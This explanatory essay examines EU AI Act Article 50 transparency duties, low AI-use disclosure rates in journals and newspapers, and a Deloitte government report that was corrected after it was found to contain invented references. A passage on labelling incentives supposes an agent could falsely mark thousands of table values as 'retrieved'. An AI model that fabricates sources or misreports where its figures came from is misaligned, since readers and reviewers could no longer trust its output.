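Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act contains two duties that affect shared records. Companies that provide AI systems must add machine-readable marks to the audio, images, video and text that the systems generate. Organisations that use the systems must visibly label deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

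Both duties have applied since 2 August 2026. But an amendment gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to start marking their output, according to Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026). The EU published the amending law only nine days before the duties took effect, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The December deadline has passed, but it is too early for a survey of compliance. Content from before August needs no label.

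The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published in June 2026, is a voluntary code with one section on marking for providers and another on visible labels for users, and it includes an optional EU icon. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged the code adequate, so companies that sign it can demonstrate compliance by following it. Companies that don't sign have to show that their own methods meet the law.

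### What the mark reveals about 48,210

In July 2026 the European Commission (2026) published guidelines on what Article 50 covers. They exclude short sequences of numbers, so a provider doesn't have to mark the 48,210 that an agent enters in the towns table. The table below applies the guidelines to other places where the number could appear.

| Where 48,210 appears | Machine-readable mark | Visible label |
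|---|---|---|
| One cell of the towns table | No | No |
| A message between two agents that nobody reads | No | No |
| An AI-written briefing for staff | Probably | No |
| An AI-written report on the authority's website, without human review | Yes | Yes |
| The same report after human review, with someone responsible for its publication | Yes | No |
| An employee's own report, with the number from a chatbot | No | No |

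The guidelines may not cover the briefing, because they exempt some internal documents. To qualify, a document must be strictly technical, and the organisation must limit it to a set group of staff and prevent them from sharing it outside.

Like any general AI notice, these marks don't show where a figure came from. A reader who distrusted marked text would distrust a correctly retrieved 48,210 in a briefing, which would be marked, more than a recalled figure in an employee's report, which would not. The guidelines also say providers don't have to keep a full history of where content came from and how it changed.

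The guidelines come close to distinguishing retrieved from recalled values by exempting output that merely reproduces existing content from the marking duty. This exemption fits a retrieved number better than a recalled one. It makes no difference for a single figure, because the exclusion for short sequences covers both. It might matter for the whole table of 3,600 values, since the guidelines don't define how long a "short" sequence can be.

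The exception for human review may improve accuracy more than the label does. The reviewer must know the subject and check the facts. A spelling check or a review by another AI system doesn't count. The exception also lapses if an AI system makes substantive changes after approval. If a planner approved the clinic report and an agent then replaced 48,210 with 51,900, the authority would probably have to review the report again or label it, even if the new number was right.

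According to Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), AI agents that deal with people must also disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they act, including when they report results, but they need not disclose where they got a figure.

### How often authors disclose AI use

There is more evidence about journals, many of which have required disclosure of AI use since 2023. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) examined 5,114 leading journals. About 70% had an AI policy, which nearly always required disclosure. Of 75,172 papers published since 2023, only 76 (0.1%) disclosed that AI had helped with the writing. The rate had risen to 0.43% by early 2025, but He and Bu estimated that AI use was still about 40 times as common as disclosure.

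That ratio is only approximate. He and Bu estimated AI use from the adjectives in abstracts, by treating the frequency of each word as a mixture:

observed frequency = (1 − α) × frequency in human text + α × frequency in AI text

The estimated AI share of a group of abstracts is the value of α that fits them best. A ratio of 40 to 1 implies an α of about 17%, which could mean that AI wrote all of 17% of the abstracts or half of 34% of them. In the second case, there would be about 80 AI users for every one who disclosed it.

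Other errors have the opposite effect. Formulaic human writing can resemble AI text. He and Bu also counted only disclosures in the methods and acknowledgements, although a few journals collect them in a submission form or cover letter. They didn't know when each journal had introduced its policy, so 0.1% isn't a compliance rate. Still, journals with a policy published two-thirds of the papers with a disclosure and made up roughly the same share of all the journals, so there is little sign that a policy made disclosure more likely.

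The American Association for Cancer Research requires authors to disclose AI use when they submit a paper. *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers* (Evanko and Di Natale) reports that an AI-text detector flagged 2,749 of 11,959 abstracts (23%) from 2024 submissions to the association's ten journals. *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025) quotes a *Nature* article reporting that fewer than a quarter of authors disclosed their AI use.

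If a detector catches a share *s* of AI texts, wrongly flags a share *f* of human ones and flags a share *q* overall, the true share of AI texts is

*u* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

The detector flagged 0.22% of abstracts from before ChatGPT's release. If that is its false-alarm rate and it misses no AI texts, *u* is 22.8%, almost the same as the share it flagged. If it instead misses one AI text in five, *u* is about 29%, so missed texts probably affect *u* more than false alarms do. The false-alarm rate may have risen since then if people have started to write more like chatbots. The detector also can't distinguish text written by AI from text that AI edited or translated.

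False alarms could matter much more in a study of orthopaedic journals by Sweeney and colleagues. The detector they used flagged about 90% of 196 articles, but only 1% of the articles disclosed AI use, although all ten journals required disclosure. *Variability in Journal and Publisher Policies on Artificial Intelligence Use* suggests that oversensitive detectors and inconsistent rules may explain part of the gap. If the detector caught every AI text but also flagged 85% of human-written articles, about a third of the articles would be AI texts, which is still more than 30 times the share that disclosed AI use.

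The results for newspapers are similar. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) reports that Pangram's AI detector flagged 9.1% of 186,507 articles, published by 1,528 newspapers in summer 2025, as partly or wholly AI-generated. The researchers then read 200 flagged articles from different newspapers and found that seven (3.5%) disclosed AI use. Most of the non-disclosure broke no published rule, because 186 of these newspapers had no public AI policy.

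Some of the researchers work for Pangram, but an independent study put the detector's false-alarm rate at 0.08%. At that rate, only about 136 of the 17,059 flagged articles would be false alarms. A second detector's results matched 78% of a sample of its "AI-generated" verdicts. If the other 22% were all mistakes, and the 200 articles had the same error rate, the disclosure rate would rise only to about 4.5%.

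More recent counts of disclosures are also low. In one ophthalmology journal, 28 of 633 articles (4.4%) from January 2024 to May 2026 disclosed AI help with writing, according to *Lexical Diffusion*. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* reports 51 of 2,046 (2.5%). Neither count shows how many authors used AI. A *Nature* survey cited in the second paper provides evidence of non-disclosure that doesn't depend on an AI detector. In that survey, 17% of mid-career researchers admitted using AI to write part of a paper without disclosing it, and another 47% said they would be willing to.

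None of these methods could identify a recalled figure. Detectors rely on words and phrasing typical of AI, which a bare number such as 48,210 doesn't have. Authors may not know the origin of their material either. Russell and colleagues describe an article that the detector classed as human-written, although it contained an AI-generated quotation that someone had probably sent to the reporter. The reporter could truthfully have said that no AI had helped to write the article.

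### Invented references in a government report

In October 2025 Deloitte's Australian firm agreed to repay part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a report to the country's employment department. The report, about a computer system that automates penalties for jobseekers, cited works that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney academic, became suspicious when he saw that the published report credited a colleague with a book outside the colleague's field. The corrected version listed 127 sources instead of 141 and disclosed the use of an OpenAI model. The department said the recommendations hadn't changed.

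Labels written by the model probably wouldn't have prevented this, because the invented references already looked like cited sources. A rule that someone must open each cited source before publication would have caught them. To catch a real book that didn't support the claim, that person would also have had to read the relevant page. The later disclosure covered the whole report, so it didn't show readers which passages came from the model.

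An invented population figure would have been harder to notice. Rudge knew the colleague's work, but few readers know a small town's population well enough to doubt a figure such as 48,210.

EU law might not have required a visible label on such a report. Under the Commission's guidelines, a consultant's AI-edited advice to a client on complying with regulations falls outside the duty to label public texts. The duty could apply once the client publishes the advice, unless someone has reviewed it properly.

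Errors of this kind seem common in AI-written news. Russell and colleagues checked 200 articles, half of which the detector had classed as AI-generated and half as human-written. They found at least one hallucinated claim in 41 of the articles classed as AI-generated and five of those classed as human-written, including invented quotations and wrong statistics. AI use is more common at smaller newspapers, so weaker editing there may explain part of the difference.

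### What a writer gains from the wrong label

Authors may have reason to fear disclosing AI use. Evanko and Di Natale found that editors rejected manuscripts with AI-generated text more often before peer review. This may be because weaker manuscripts contain more AI text, but an author deciding whether to disclose could easily conclude that editors penalise AI text. Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, points out that journals don't say how disclosure affects their assessment, and that many require it for editing but not for checking grammar, though the two can be hard to tell apart.

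Opinions differ on how far this excuses authors for not disclosing AI use. He and Bu call authors cautious, whereas the data scientist Alex Glynn compares non-disclosure to hiding a conflict of interest. "I would describe it as a lie," Glynn told Bradford, in *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*.

*Disclosure in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Aldawsari, 2026) criticises yes-or-no disclosures of AI use because they don't distinguish minor language help from AI use that affects how authors interpret their data.

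A more specific label can tempt the writer to choose the wrong one. Suppose an employee has a recalled 48,210 and the table accepts only retrieved values. Looking the number up costs *k* minutes, and getting an entry accepted is worth *g* minutes to the employee. If an auditor checks a share *a* of entries and a discovered false label costs the employee *L* minutes, lying is the employee's best option when

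*aL* < *k* and *aL* < *g*.

If a lookup takes five minutes, correcting a discovered lie takes an hour, and an accepted entry is worth more than five minutes of the employee's time, the auditor would have to check at least one entry in twelve, or 25 entries for 300 populations. This assumes that a check always exposes a false label and that the employee cares only about time. The calculation applies to an AI agent only if its developers penalise false labels in training.

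Checking a label also takes much longer than writing one. An agent can label all 3,600 values in the towns table "retrieved" in a few minutes. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people took about 46 seconds to judge each entry against the full article. At that rate, checking the whole table would take about 46 hours.

Some false labels arise without dishonesty, when people leave a form's default value in place. Suppose that 24 of the 300 populations are recalled and the rest are retrieved, and that writers fill in the origin field correctly for half of each group and skip it for the other half. If the default is "retrieved", 12 recalled values will be falsely labelled. If the default is "origin unknown", no label will be false, but 150 populations will be labelled unknown, including 138 that were retrieved. Software that fills in the field from its query log could correctly label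 most of those 138.

### Labels that disappear on export

An accurate label can still disappear when someone moves the data. A spreadsheet may store the label as a cell colour, a comment or a link, but exporting to CSV, a plain-text format for tables, removes all three. A label in a separate column survives the export but is lost if someone then copies only the populations into a briefing. Writing "48,210 (recalled)" in the cell would preserve the label through both steps, but the spreadsheet would treat the entry as text and omit it from the total.

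A search found no measurements of how often this happens, but the Commission's guidelines treat export as a risk. They allow some products, such as a car's navigation system, to use less robust marks in a file's metadata only if the product prevents its output from being exported. A watermark in the wording of a text can survive copying, but it works only where the model is free to choose between words, and a correct population figure leaves no such choice.

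The guidelines only encourage online platforms and others who distribute content to preserve the marks. The health authority could set a stricter rule for its own table and have the export program include the label with every figure. An employee who retyped 48,210 from the screen would still be copying the figure without its label.
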